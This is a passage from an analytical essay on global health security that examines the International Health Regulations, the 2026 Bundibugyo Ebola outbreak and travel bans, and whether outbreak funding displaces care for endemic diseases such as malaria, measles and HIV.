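An older version of this dilemma appears in the Nuffield Trust collection, where Feldbaum and Lee quote the epidemiologist Bill Foege, who advised colleagues to "tie the needs of the poor" to the fears of the rich because the rich would otherwise not invest. They also quote the physician Paul Farmer, who lamented that people working in places like Haiti could hope at best for "trickle-down funds" when the diseases of the poor counted as American security interests. The collection's editors thought public health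 would lose control of its own agenda if it went begging to security officials, and preferred partnership or independence.

There is a persuasive case for reserving the PHEIC for events that are changing quickly, since declaring one every year for malaria would make it useless for anything else. But that case gives a health minister no reason to rank a possible pandemic above a disease that is filling the wards today. Foege's advice also works only while the rich are frightened. Many practitioners dropped HIV from their lists once treatment made it less frightening, though it was still killing more than half a million people a year.

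## Who must detect and report outbreaks, and at what cost

Under the IHR of 1969, governments focused much of their effort on ports and airports, where officials inspected ships, checked vaccination certificates and held back travellers who might be infected. But an infected person can reach another continent in a day, while Ebola symptoms take two to 21 days to appear, so airport temperature scanners will miss many infected travellers. After SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, governments agreed to put more effort into detecting and stopping outbreaks where they start.

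That change also shifted work to other governments. Britain pays for quarantine at Heathrow, but under the 2005 rules its safety also depends on a nurse in the eastern DRC detecting and reporting outbreaks, and the Congolese government has to train, pay and supply her.

### From the first patient to the foreign reaction

The Ebola epidemic that began in the DRC in 2026 went through every step of this chain. On 5 May, WHO learned of an unknown disease killing people, including health workers, in the Mongbwalu area of Ituri province, according to PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026), a briefing from WHO's office for the Americas. The first samples tested negative on the standard Ebola test at a laboratory in the region. The national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, then sequenced the virus and on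 15 May confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola with no licensed vaccine, in eight samples. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

The health ministry declared an outbreak immediately. On 17 May, the WHO Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern covering the DRC and Uganda (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). A day later, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from both countries and from South Sudan (Scientific American, *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads*, 2026).

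Confirmation came ten days after the alert, and the disease had been spreading for some time before that. The foreign restrictions came three days after confirmation. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late.

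Those deaths are a good argument for the duty to detect, because an earlier warning from Ituri would have helped people in Ituri most. The virus also reached Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, but the great majority of the dead were Congolese.

### The core capacities and how they are scored

Annex 1 of the IHR lists the core capacities that every state must have, rich or poor. In outline, they are:

| Level | What the state must be able to do |
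|---|---|
| Local | Notice more illness or death than is normal for the time and place, report it at once and begin basic control measures |
| District or province | Confirm the report, support the local response and pass on anything urgent |
| National | Assess urgent reports within 48 hours, notify WHO when required, and send specialists, supplies and laboratory help at any hour |
| Designated airports, ports and land crossings | Provide medical care and inspections, and assess or quarantine travellers in an emergency |

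Rushton notes that negotiators knew many developing states would need to invest heavily to meet these requirements. States had until June 2012 and could get extensions to 2016. By late 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, only 64 had told WHO they were ready.

WHO tracks progress in two ways. Each state must fill in an annual self-assessment, which now has 35 indicators in 15 areas, from laboratories to food safety. A state can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which WHO introduced in 2016 after the GHSA tried a similar scheme. The government first grades itself. A team of foreign and WHO experts then visits for about a week, questions officials and agrees final scores with them. Each indicator is scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

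A ministry that grades itself has a reason to inflate its marks, to reassure tourists, and a reason to lower them, to attract donors. The JEE reduces this problem, but the host government still has to agree to the result. Both methods also weight plans, laws and equipment more heavily than speed. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed a simpler test called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and begin investigating, and seven to complete the first response measures.

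### What the capacities cost and who pays

Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2017 an international working group convened by the World Bank put it at roughly 50 cents to a dollar per person per year in most countries. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed $26.4 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, or about $4 per person. The second estimate covers more activities, so the two do not directly conflict, but it is unclear which one a finance minister should use to set a budget.

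Even the lower figure is a lot for some governments. In several of the poorest countries, the state spends less than $10 per person a year on health from its own revenue, so a dollar per person for outbreak capacities would be more than a tenth of that spending.

The original Article 44 of the IHR required states to help one another raise this money only "to the extent possible". It set no amount, even though states had a deadline for building the capacities. This asymmetry is the best evidence for the complaint about duties, and readers can see it in the text of the rules without guessing at the drafters' motives.

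Donors have still helped to pay. The GHSA has no common fund, but the United States committed about $1 billion to it over five years, initially for work in 17 countries. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, makes grants to poorer countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Donor and recipient governments have equal numbers of seats on its board, which is unusually favorable to recipients. By the end of 2024 the Fund had awarded $885 million, including emergency grants for mpox. The World Bank and WHO had estimated the gap in international funding at $10.5 billion a year, so these awards would have covered about a month of it.

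Donors can also withdraw funding. The United States has cancelled about 80 per cent of the global health awards made by its aid agency, USAID, according to *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Reza Khabook on Völkerrechtsblog. Thousands of community health workers who had watched for unusual illness lost their jobs, and American officials learned of the 2026 Ebola outbreak only after it had crossed a border. Germany has also cut its contributions to WHO, although it has pledged about €160 million in development aid to the DRC and Uganda for 2026 and 2027.

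These cuts do not entirely fit the charge of Northern bias, because a government that cared only about its own safety would have kept paying for the early warning. But the Congolese government still had to detect and report outbreaks after the funding ended.

### Capacity scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 let researchers test whether preparedness scores predicted how well countries would handle an outbreak. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which American researchers produced separately from WHO's assessments, had ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both went on to have high death rates. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores on the index or the JEE and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. In 2022 a larger study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* also found no meaningful link between standard preparedness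 scores and infection or death rates. People's trust in their government and in one another predicted infection rates better.

This comparison has two problems. Countries with weak laboratories missed many COVID-19 deaths, so they look more successful than they were, and poorer countries have younger populations, who were less likely to die of the disease. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower mortality, although the United States remained a conspicuous exception. Several of the researchers had helped to produce the index, but the adjustments are sensible.

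The scores therefore probably measure something useful, at least for the index, but they do not measure whether a president will listen to advisers or whether the public will cooperate. National death rates in a pandemic are also an indirect test of core capacities, because states build these mainly to stop an outbreak before it becomes a pandemic.

### Poorer countries in the research literature

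Complacency may have been part of the trouble in wealthy countries. Brown, Bridge and colleagues (2022), in *The role of health systems for health security*, suggest that governments there assumed threats would mostly affect the Global South and that their own systems were ready. They base this partly on a scoping review, a broad survey of published research. The team, which included WHO staff, searched for English-language journal articles up to July 2020 and sorted 203 relevant publications by the wealth of the countries they covered (the total is given as 204 in the review's text). Of these, 93 dealt with low- and middle-income countries and only 35 with high-income ones. The rest compared both groups or had no geographical focus. Ebola in West Africa alone accounted for 35 publications.

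Brown and colleagues conclude that the literature tends to treat the Global South as the source of the health security problem. Publication counts alone cannot establish this, because they show where researchers looked, and a paper on Uganda might portray the country as a danger to others, a victim of neglect or a model to copy. Low- and middle-income countries are also, if anything, slightly underrepresented. They have about five-sixths of the world's people and account for 73 per cent of the publications that covered only them or only high-income countries.

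The search also affected the result. Brown and colleagues looked for work linking health security to health systems, a subject that attracts people who study weak systems, and they stopped searching before most research on COVID-19 in Europe and North America had appeared. They acknowledge as a limitation that a single reviewer selected the studies in each category.

The content of the articles is better evidence than their number. Brown and colleagues quote one on how "the world's weakest health systems threaten global health security". They also found that about half of the articles on Europe and North America dealt with pandemics, infections such as Ebola and Zika, travel medicine or action abroad. This supports their reading, though that reading is still a judgement about emphasis. They add that researchers who see poorer countries only as a source of danger will miss what those countries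 could teach them.

### Whether the same laboratories serve endemic disease

Defenders of the core capacities reply that a laboratory is useful regardless of why it was built. The first edition of the JEE supports this argument. It assessed whether a country could carry out ten core tests. Six were the same everywhere (influenza, polio, HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and typhoid), and each country chose the other four. A government that worked towards a high laboratory score would therefore also improve its diagnosis of several major endemic diseases.

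Brown and colleagues collected further examples. Uganda improved its refrigerated transport of samples and its testing for priority pathogens. In the DRC, simple improvements in data management and training made the response to Ebola faster and more effective. In Cyprus, better information sharing helped both emergency planning and routine services. One literature review in their sample found that new surveillance systems could improve patients' care as well as preparedness.

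In many of the best-known examples, however, investment in fighting existing diseases helped prepare a country for new ones. When Ebola reached Lagos in 2014, Nigeria stopped it after 20 cases, using staff and an emergency centre from its polio programme. South Africa's skill in sequencing coronaviruses grew largely out of research on HIV and tuberculosis. These cases provide less evidence about whether money for outbreaks reaches patients with malaria.

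There is also evidence against the reply. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Kenya which argued that health security often improves surveillance in isolation, with less benefit to the wider system. They found many articles on training epidemiologists and laboratory staff, but none on the wider health workforce. A clinic can send a sample to an excellent laboratory and still have no doctor to treat the patient. Shared benefits are real, but they depend on what a government buys. A general laboratory and a paid nurse help with almost every health problem, while an airport scanner is of little use in treating malaria.

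### The penalty for reporting

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days. If it says nothing, the outbreak might fade unnoticed, but it might also grow, and WHO may hear about it from other sources. The 2005 rules were meant to make reporting the better choice by limiting how other states could react. Under Article 43, a state can go beyond WHO's recommendations only if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work as well. It must explain significant restrictions to WHO within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider them but can't force it to.

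In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, EU governments agreed to restrict travel, and the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry said the travel restrictions were like punishing the country for its advanced genomic sequencing.

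Omicron had already reached Europe when South Africa reported it. Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the report. In those first days nobody knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it, so a government could reasonably have wanted even a short delay in its spread. That reason no longer justified the American ban by mid-December, when Britain and Denmark had each confirmed thousands of cases but the ban still covered only the eight African countries. The United States lifted it on 31 December, when Omicron was already causing most new infections there.

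Wealthy countries can also face travel bans after reporting a new variant. In December 2020, more than 40 countries barred travellers from Britain after it announced that a faster-spreading variant was circulating there. The British economy could absorb the bans more easily than Botswana's could. The Omicron bans are open to criticism because they stayed in place for southern Africa when European countries with large outbreaks faced no equivalent ban.

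Africa CDC's *Statement against Travel Restrictions in Response to Mpox and Marburg Virus Outbreaks* (2024) argues that such bans could revive the mistrust between North and South left by COVID-19. The agency had to repeat the argument in 2026, when 15 countries imposed travel restrictions within two weeks of the Ebola declaration, according to its director, Jean Kaseya, cited in Cullinan (2026), *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*. Several governments' restrictions covered South Sudan, which had recorded no cases. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the United States also planned an Americans-only quarantine centre on a military base in Kenya, with no role for Kenyan health officials, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

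By mid-June Uganda had 19 confirmed Ebola cases and two deaths, and almost all of the patients had come from the DRC. A senior Ugandan health official complained in AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) that blanket restrictions undermined confidence in countries that report openly. In July Kaseya asked Washington to lift its travel ban on Uganda, which by then had discharged its last patient, according to Citizen Digital's *Africa CDC says US should lift Ebola travel restrictions on Uganda*. WHO's advisers also praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease in *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

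But Uganda had closed its own border with the DRC in May. AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026) explains that WHO advises against such closures because people switch to informal routes where nobody checks them. The United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Bahrain were among the other countries with restrictions. Frightened governments everywhere restrict entry, and they lose very little by doing so.

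It is harder to show that the penalty stops countries from reporting. South Africa reported further Omicron subvariants in 2022, and the DRC and Uganda were open about Ebola in 2026 despite what had happened to South Africa. But researchers cannot count outbreaks that governments successfully hide. In November 2026, WHO recommended a less damaging alternative, in which other countries identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed, without unnecessary interference with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

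### What the 2024 amendments changed

After COVID-19, states submitted more than 300 proposals to amend the IHR. Wealthy states mostly wanted faster sharing of information, while developing states wanted money and reliable access to medical products. The World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments made equity and solidarity principles of the rules and gave WHO a duty to help states obtain health products fairly during an emergency. They also created two new bodies:

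- The States Parties Committee, in which all the states bound by the amendments oversee how the rules are carried out.
- The Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is meant to identify gaps in funding and help countries find money. It is not a fund, and donors' contributions remain voluntary.

The amended rules also require states to maintain or increase their own funding for the IHR, but only "as necessary" and within available resources. In June 2024, the NUS Centre for International Law (2024) in Singapore judged that the new mechanisms were mainly soft, consultative or voluntary, and weaker than those in an earlier draft. That seems right on finance, because poor countries gained a place to ask for help but no claim to any particular amount. Meanwhile, the list of core capacities grew, with new requirements on prevention, access to health products and misinformation.

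The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Unlike the separate Pandemic Agreement, they did not need ratification. According to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, they bound every state that had not rejected them or entered a reservation by 19 July. The United States rejected them and has since left WHO. Five EU members also rejected the amendments, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026): the Netherlands, Slovakia, Italy, the Czech Republic and Austria. The Dutch, Czech and Austrian governments said only that they could not finish their domestic procedures in time. Several of the states best able to pay are therefore outside the new arrangements.

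Progress since then has been slow. In October 2025, WHO's Western Pacific region became the first to endorse measurable targets for carrying out the amendments, an official told PINA, a Pacific news service. The States Parties Committee was not due to meet until 31 August 2026, almost a year after the amendments took effect, and its first task was to settle its own terms of reference and those of the financial mechanism.

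Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for Third World Network, objected to the drafts prepared for that meeting. The committee's draft terms described states' duties in some detail but did not mention oversight of WHO's own, including its duty on fair access to health products. The committee's chair and vice-chair, with help from WHO's secretariat, would choose its expert advisers, so most states would have little say. The network is an advocate, and these were only drafts, but one of its complaints is easy to check. The amended rules require WHO to publish assessments of which health products are needed in an emergency and whether people can get and afford them, but Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar wrote that WHO had published no such information three and a half months into the Ebola emergency.

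## Whether outbreak spending displaces care for endemic disease

People who say that outbreak spending comes at the expense of endemic disease may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Mismatch: donors spend more on outbreaks than the burden of disease would justify. Figures for spending and burden are enough to show this.
- Diversion: donors or governments pay for outbreak work with money or staff that would otherwise have gone to endemic disease. This takes some evidence of what would have happened without the outbreak work, such as a malaria budget that shrank when an outbreak budget grew, and for no other reason.
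- Disruption: patients with other illnesses lose their usual care during an outbreak. The evidence would be extra deaths from those illnesses. Anyone who blames the security framing must also separate the harm done by the response from the harm done by the virus.

A mismatch between spending and disease burden does not prove that money was diverted, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, warns in its chapter *Framing of Health as a Security Issue* that securitization can misallocate scarce resources and undermine universal health coverage. But it accepts that describing Ebola as a threat in 2014 increased the amount and speed of aid. If total aid grew, at least some of the Ebola money was new, and malaria patients did not necessarily lose any.

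### Health aid and the burden of disease

*Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of aid with disease burden. It used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. About 322,000 of them, worth $332 billion, dealt with a major disease. It then compared each disease's share of the money with its share of the global burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to death or illness.

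| Disease group | Share of health aid | Share of global burden |
|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 34% | 6% |
| Malaria and neglected tropical diseases | 12% | 5% |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 12% | 3% |
| Non-communicable diseases | 2.5% | 59.5% |

HIV and malaria, both endemic in much of Africa, received a larger share of health aid than their share of the global disease burden, while heart disease, cancer and diabetes received much less than theirs. This is not the mismatch that critics of health security describe. It is also smaller than it looks, because the global burden includes people in wealthy countries, where non-communicable diseases cause most illness and aid plays no part.

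COVID-19 fits the charge better. Aid for respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, reached $25.3 billion in 2020 and was still $15.3 billion in 2022. Stürenburg and colleagues also checked whether countries with a heavier burden of a disease received more aid per person for it. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.78 for malaria and neglected tropical diseases and 0.71 for HIV. It was much weaker for respiratory infections and tuberculosis, but rose to 0.63 when they left out the pandemic years. At least in a pandemic, outbreak aid matches disease burden less closely than aid for endemic disease does.

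The researchers rightly do not claim that aid should match disease burden exactly. A donor may reasonably prioritize a disease that is cheap to prevent, one that spreads, or one that the patient's own government can't afford to treat.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, tracks a wider range of health aid that includes private foundations and charities. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) reports that HIV received 24 per cent of this aid in the 2000s, general support for health systems 18 per cent, and newborn and child health 14 per cent. IHME estimated aid for pandemic preparedness at $374 million in 2019, less than 1 per cent of the total, so before COVID-19 it was too small to have displaced much.

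Health aid barely changed between 2011 and 2019, then rose quickly to $80.3 billion in 2021. Apeagyei and colleagues describe the COVID-19 money as a mixture of "new and repurposed funds". The repurposed part is evidence of diversion, but much of the money must have been new, because the total rose. By 2024 health aid had fallen back to $49.6 billion.

Aid has also shifted between countries. Gheorghe, Demeshko and Baker (2026), in *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*, calculate that low-income countries received close to 70 per cent of health aid in the early 2000s and receive less than 40 per cent today. This is partly because many countries have grown richer and left the low-income group. But a critic who cares most about the world's poorest people has at least as much reason to object to this trend as to how aid is divided between outbreaks and endemic disease.

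### Research on neglected and emerging diseases

Impact Global Health, a research group, tracks spending on new drugs, vaccines and tests in an annual survey called G-FINDER. The group's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts funding for neglected diseases, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, at $4.17 billion for 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak.

Funders committed at least $14.4 billion in research grants for diseases with pandemic potential between 2020 and 2024, an average of about $2.9 billion a year. This average is only roughly comparable with the figure for neglected diseases, which covers one year's spending, because the grants may run for several years. The grant total is also a minimum. Still, the figures give no sign that funding for research on pandemic threats has far exceeded funding for research on neglected diseases.

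COVID-19 may have taken some money from neglected diseases, but the timing suggests that it was not the main cause of the decline in their funding. More than half of the fall since 2018 came in 2022, when funding dropped by about $350 million, which Impact Global Health attributes to inflation. Funding fell by roughly $270 million between 2018 and 2021, and some of that money could have been diverted to COVID-19, since laboratories worldwide switched to the coronavirus in 2020.

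The spending is skewed more by geography than by disease. Ravelo (2025), in *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*, reports that the vast majority of funding for neglected and emerging diseases between 2007 and 2023 went to institutions in high-income countries. This is a kind of Northern bias, but it affects malaria research as well as Ebola research, so moving money from one disease to the other would not correct it.

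### Ebola and measles in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Two epidemics in the DRC have become the standard example of a mismatch between spending and disease burden. An Ebola outbreak in the east of the country lasted from August 2018 to June 2020. Measles is endemic in the DRC, but in 2019 the country had the world's largest measles epidemic, which reached all 26 provinces. In January 2020, WHO published how much money had been raised to fight measles, which allows a rough comparison with Ebola funding.

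| | Ebola, August 2018 to June 2020 | Measles, January 2019 to early January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,470 | about 310,000 (suspected) |
| Deaths | 2,287 | about 6,000 |
| Money for the response | about $700 million | $27.6 million |
| Dollars per case | about $200,000 | about $90 |
| Dollars per death | about $306,000 | about $4,600 |

On these figures, the Ebola response received about 65 times as much per death as the measles response. The ratio is rough because published totals for Ebola differ in whether they include security, aid to local communities and preparations in neighbouring countries, and the measles figure leaves out routine vaccination, which accounts for most measles spending. WHO also wanted another $40 million for measles. If donors had supplied all of it, measles would have received about $9,700 for each of the roughly 7,000 deaths by the end of the epidemic in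 August 2020. Ebola would still have received about 30 times as much per death.

Dollars per death is a poor measure of whether the money was well spent, because it counts only the people who died, so preventing deaths makes the ratio look worse. If the Ebola response had cost the same but failed, and 20,000 people had died, the figure would have dropped to $35,000 per death and the spending would have looked much less extravagant.

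The relevant measure is the cost per death averted, which depends on a guess about how many people would have died without the response. Suppose this outbreak would have killed as many people as the West African epidemic did, about 11,300. The response then averted about 9,000 deaths, at $78,000 each. To bring the cost down to $10,000 each, it would have had to avert 70,000 deaths, six times the West African toll. An epidemic that large was conceivable, since the virus reached Goma, a city of perhaps two million people on the Rwandan border, in July 2019, but it would have been much worse than any Ebola outbreak up to that time.

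Vaccinating a child against measles in a mass campaign costs a few dollars at most, so the missing $40 million, about 6 per cent of the Ebola money, would probably have saved lives more cheaply. Donors need not have spent less on Ebola, since they could easily have afforded both. The shortfall suggests that fear of a disease influenced them more than the number of children it was killing.

The Congolese case is weaker as evidence that the Ebola response took resources from measles care. Ebola was confined to three eastern provinces, while measles was killing children across the country, mostly in places with no Ebola response to draw away nurses or vaccines. The measles epidemic had an older cause in low vaccination coverage, with only about 57 per cent of Congolese infants receiving a first dose of measles vaccine in 2018. Much of the Ebola money also came because of alarm about Ebola. A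 week after WHO declared an international emergency in July 2019, the World Bank announced up to $300 million, and there is little reason to think it would have offered the same sum for measles.

Some of the outbreak money also went to endemic disease. In November 2018, health workers in the city of Beni began a campaign to give antimalarial drugs to as many as 450,000 people and to hand out bed nets, because malaria patients with fever were filling the Ebola centres. The same problem returned in 2026. The Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026) summarises an argument by Bill Steiger, head of the charity Malaria No More, that some people who think they have malaria put off an Ebola test, while others who do have malaria overwhelm the Ebola treatment centres. An official who cares only about containing Ebola therefore has good reason to pay for malaria control, though perhaps only in the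 districts where Ebola is spreading.

### Care lost during the West African Ebola epidemic

The evidence for disruption is strong. During the epidemic of 2014–16, many clinics in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone closed, and patients stayed away from others. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues (2016) modelled what would have happened if access to treatment for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis had fallen by half. They estimated the extra deaths from the three diseases as follows:

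- Guinea: 6,269
- Liberia: 1,535
- Sierra Leone: 2,819

One study estimated that if the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in West Africa halved access to health care, it led to about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis, nearly as many as died of Ebola itself. Patrick Walker and colleagues (2015) modelled the extreme case in which malaria care stopped, and estimated that this would have caused 10,900 additional malaria deaths in 2014. Another study estimated that Sierra Leone had at least 3,600 additional maternal deaths, newborn deaths and stillbirths.

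These deaths are estimates from a model, and the total depends heavily on the assumed loss of care. If access fell by a quarter rather than half, the toll would be considerably lower. But surveys and clinic records confirm that people used health services much less, and in countries with so much malaria that would certainly have killed many of them.

It is much harder to say how many of these deaths resulted from treating Ebola as a security threat, because the virus alone did a great deal of the damage. It killed about 8 per cent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives, and patients reasonably feared catching it at a clinic. Neither effect depended on whether officials in New York or Geneva called the disease a security threat.

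The security response also caused some harm. In August 2014, Liberian soldiers sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia, and a teenager died after they fired on protesters. Such coercion made people less willing to report illness of any kind. Later that year, American troops built 11 Ebola treatment units in Liberia, but nine never treated an Ebola patient because the epidemic was already receding when they opened. The same money could have kept ordinary clinics running.

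But anything that shortened the epidemic also shortened the disruption to routine care, and People's Health Movement accepts that the American deployment is generally thought to have helped. To isolate the effect of the security framing, researchers would need to compare districts with similar outbreaks but different levels of coercion or of support for ordinary clinics. The models can't do this because they vary only how much care patients received, not why they lost it. The epidemic itself probably caused most of the extra deaths. The fairer criticism of the security approach is that its planners thought of malaria drugs and safe childbirth as separate from the emergency, at least at first.

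### HIV and the argument that security language brings new money

Defenders of the security framing argue that it enlarges the health budget, and their best example is HIV. In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue. The resolution dealt with the effect of HIV on peacekeeping operations, and Akhavein and colleagues think concern about combat effectiveness motivated it. In 2003 the United States launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), initially promising $15 billion over five years. According to figures compiled by Stürenburg and colleagues, annual aid for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections rose from $174 million in 2000 to $6.9 billion in 2022.

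The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives. Even if the true number is half that, very few aid programmes have done as much good. Akhavein and colleagues, who criticise security language, acknowledge that the money it attracted has benefited the countries that received it.

The money for HIV does not seem to have come from aid for other diseases. Over the same period, annual aid for malaria and neglected tropical diseases grew from $77 million to $3.6 billion, and aid for nutrition from $93 million to $4.3 billion. If the total budget had been fixed, more money for HIV would have meant less for something else. Some diversion probably happened inside recipient countries, where well-funded HIV programmes could hire nurses away from general clinics, but aid totals do not measure this.

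It is uncertain how much the security argument contributed to the increase. PEPFAR came almost three years after the resolution, and President George W. Bush presented it as a "work of mercy". By then the price of HIV drugs had dropped from about $12,000 per patient a year to less than $300, which made mass treatment in Africa affordable for the first time. Religious groups and AIDS activists had also campaigned for it. The security argument probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of presidents and finance ministers, but it was one influence among several.

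Calling a problem a security threat also does not always bring funding. Akhavein and colleagues point to climate change, which governments have described that way for years without spending accordingly. Britain granted more than 100 new drilling licences in the North Sea in 2023.

Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006). He accepted that security language could raise political support and money for a disease that governments had neglected, and that this could save many lives. Against that he set several dangers:

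- Responsibility might pass from civil society to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
- Governments might give treatment first to soldiers and officials, since they matter most to the security of the state.
- Describing HIV as a threat could increase the stigma that AIDS activists were trying to reduce.
- International help would come to depend on the donor's national interest and not on concern for the sick.

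He did not conclude that the security framing was always wrong, but he wanted those who used it to watch for these dangers and limit them. The worst dangers did not occur on a large scale in PEPFAR, which paid to treat millions of ordinary people. But his last point was a good warning, because a government can change its mind about what its national interest requires.

*The Politics of Exceptionalism* (Kirk and McDonald, 2021) describes a related worry in the research literature, called the "attention or neglect" dilemma, that a focus on outbreaks reduces attention to long-term problems. HIV does not fit that idea easily, since it kept its funding for two decades.

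### Outbreak money in the American budget

The United States has been the largest donor to global health, so if diversion is happening anywhere, it should be visible in the US budget. *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, gives the amounts for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

| Purpose | Funding, fiscal year 2026 |
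|---|---|
| HIV | $5.2 billion |
| Maternal and child health | $1.29 billion |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | $1.25 billion |
| Global health security | $1.1 billion |
| Malaria | about $1 billion |
| Family planning and reproductive health | about $600 million |
| Tuberculosis | $390 million |
| Nutrition | $165 million |
| Neglected tropical diseases | between $100 million and $115 million |

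One trend supports the charge. Global health security grew from 3 per cent of the budget in 2017 to 10 per cent in 2026. Over the same years, malaria funding rose only from $963 million to about $1 billion, a cut of roughly a fifth after inflation. Congress could have drawn on the security budget to protect malaria programmes.

But the budget does not look as if money has simply moved from endemic disease to outbreaks. HIV's share has stayed between 42 and 50 per cent throughout. Security funding rose mainly in response to Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, and it has fallen every year recently, along with funding for the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Global Fund also gained from COVID-19. In 2021 Congress gave it $3.5 billion in emergency money, nearly three times its regular American contribution for 2026, to limit the damage that the pandemic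 was doing to HIV programmes. Congress would hardly have provided this money without the pandemic.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the largest donors cut health aid sharply. The American cuts to disease surveillance are hard to explain if donors act only to protect themselves. The full list of cuts shows whether donors spared outbreak work elsewhere.

Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), which presents IHME's latest estimates, reports that health aid fell by 12 per cent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by another 5 per cent in 2026. Apeagyei and colleagues had expected a 22 per cent fall in 2025 because they assumed that the United States would cut its contribution by about two-thirds. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that official health aid in 2026 will be 63 per cent below its 2022 level. That comparison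 exaggerates the loss to endemic disease because spending on COVID-19 peaked in 2022.

The cuts did not follow the pattern that the charge would predict:

- HIV lost the most money. Donor governments gave $6.2 billion in 2025, down by $2.1 billion or 25 per cent, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). Other donors' contributions stayed flat, so the fall was entirely American. The administration did exempt some HIV treatment from its freeze on aid in early 2025 because it was life-saving.
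- Family planning lost everything. The administration stopped all American funding and activities in 2025, although Congress continues to appropriate money for them.
- Global health security lost money too. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026) lists it among the areas that Congress cut for 2026, along with HIV, tuberculosis and the Global Fund. It was also one of the areas exposed when Congress cancelled $500 million of earlier health funding in 2025, and HIV and malaria were not.
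- Neglected tropical diseases are in doubt. Congress still provides the money, but KFF notes that the administration's new health strategy does not mention them.

Much of the damage came from the administration's failure to spend money that Congress had approved. Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) puts this underspending at billions of dollars. Some of the HIV money could still be spent later. The cancellation of most of USAID's health awards left about $12.7 billion in commitments unfulfilled, according to *Financing the transition*, a proposal for sustaining disease control after the cuts.

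The State Department has since negotiated health agreements with individual governments. Bass's *By-disease investment trends for the first 15 American global health agreements* found that HIV funding in those 15 countries would fall by roughly 25 per cent between 2026 and 2029, but that no area of health would lose all its funding.

Donors' stated reasons for cutting aid had little to do with outbreaks. President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid in January 2025 on the grounds that it did not serve American interests. Britain cut its aid budget to pay for defence. Apeagyei and colleagues report that other governments also cited defence, or the cost of settling migrants at home. In 2026 Britain made the largest cut of any donor, reducing health aid by 37 per cent, or $891 million.

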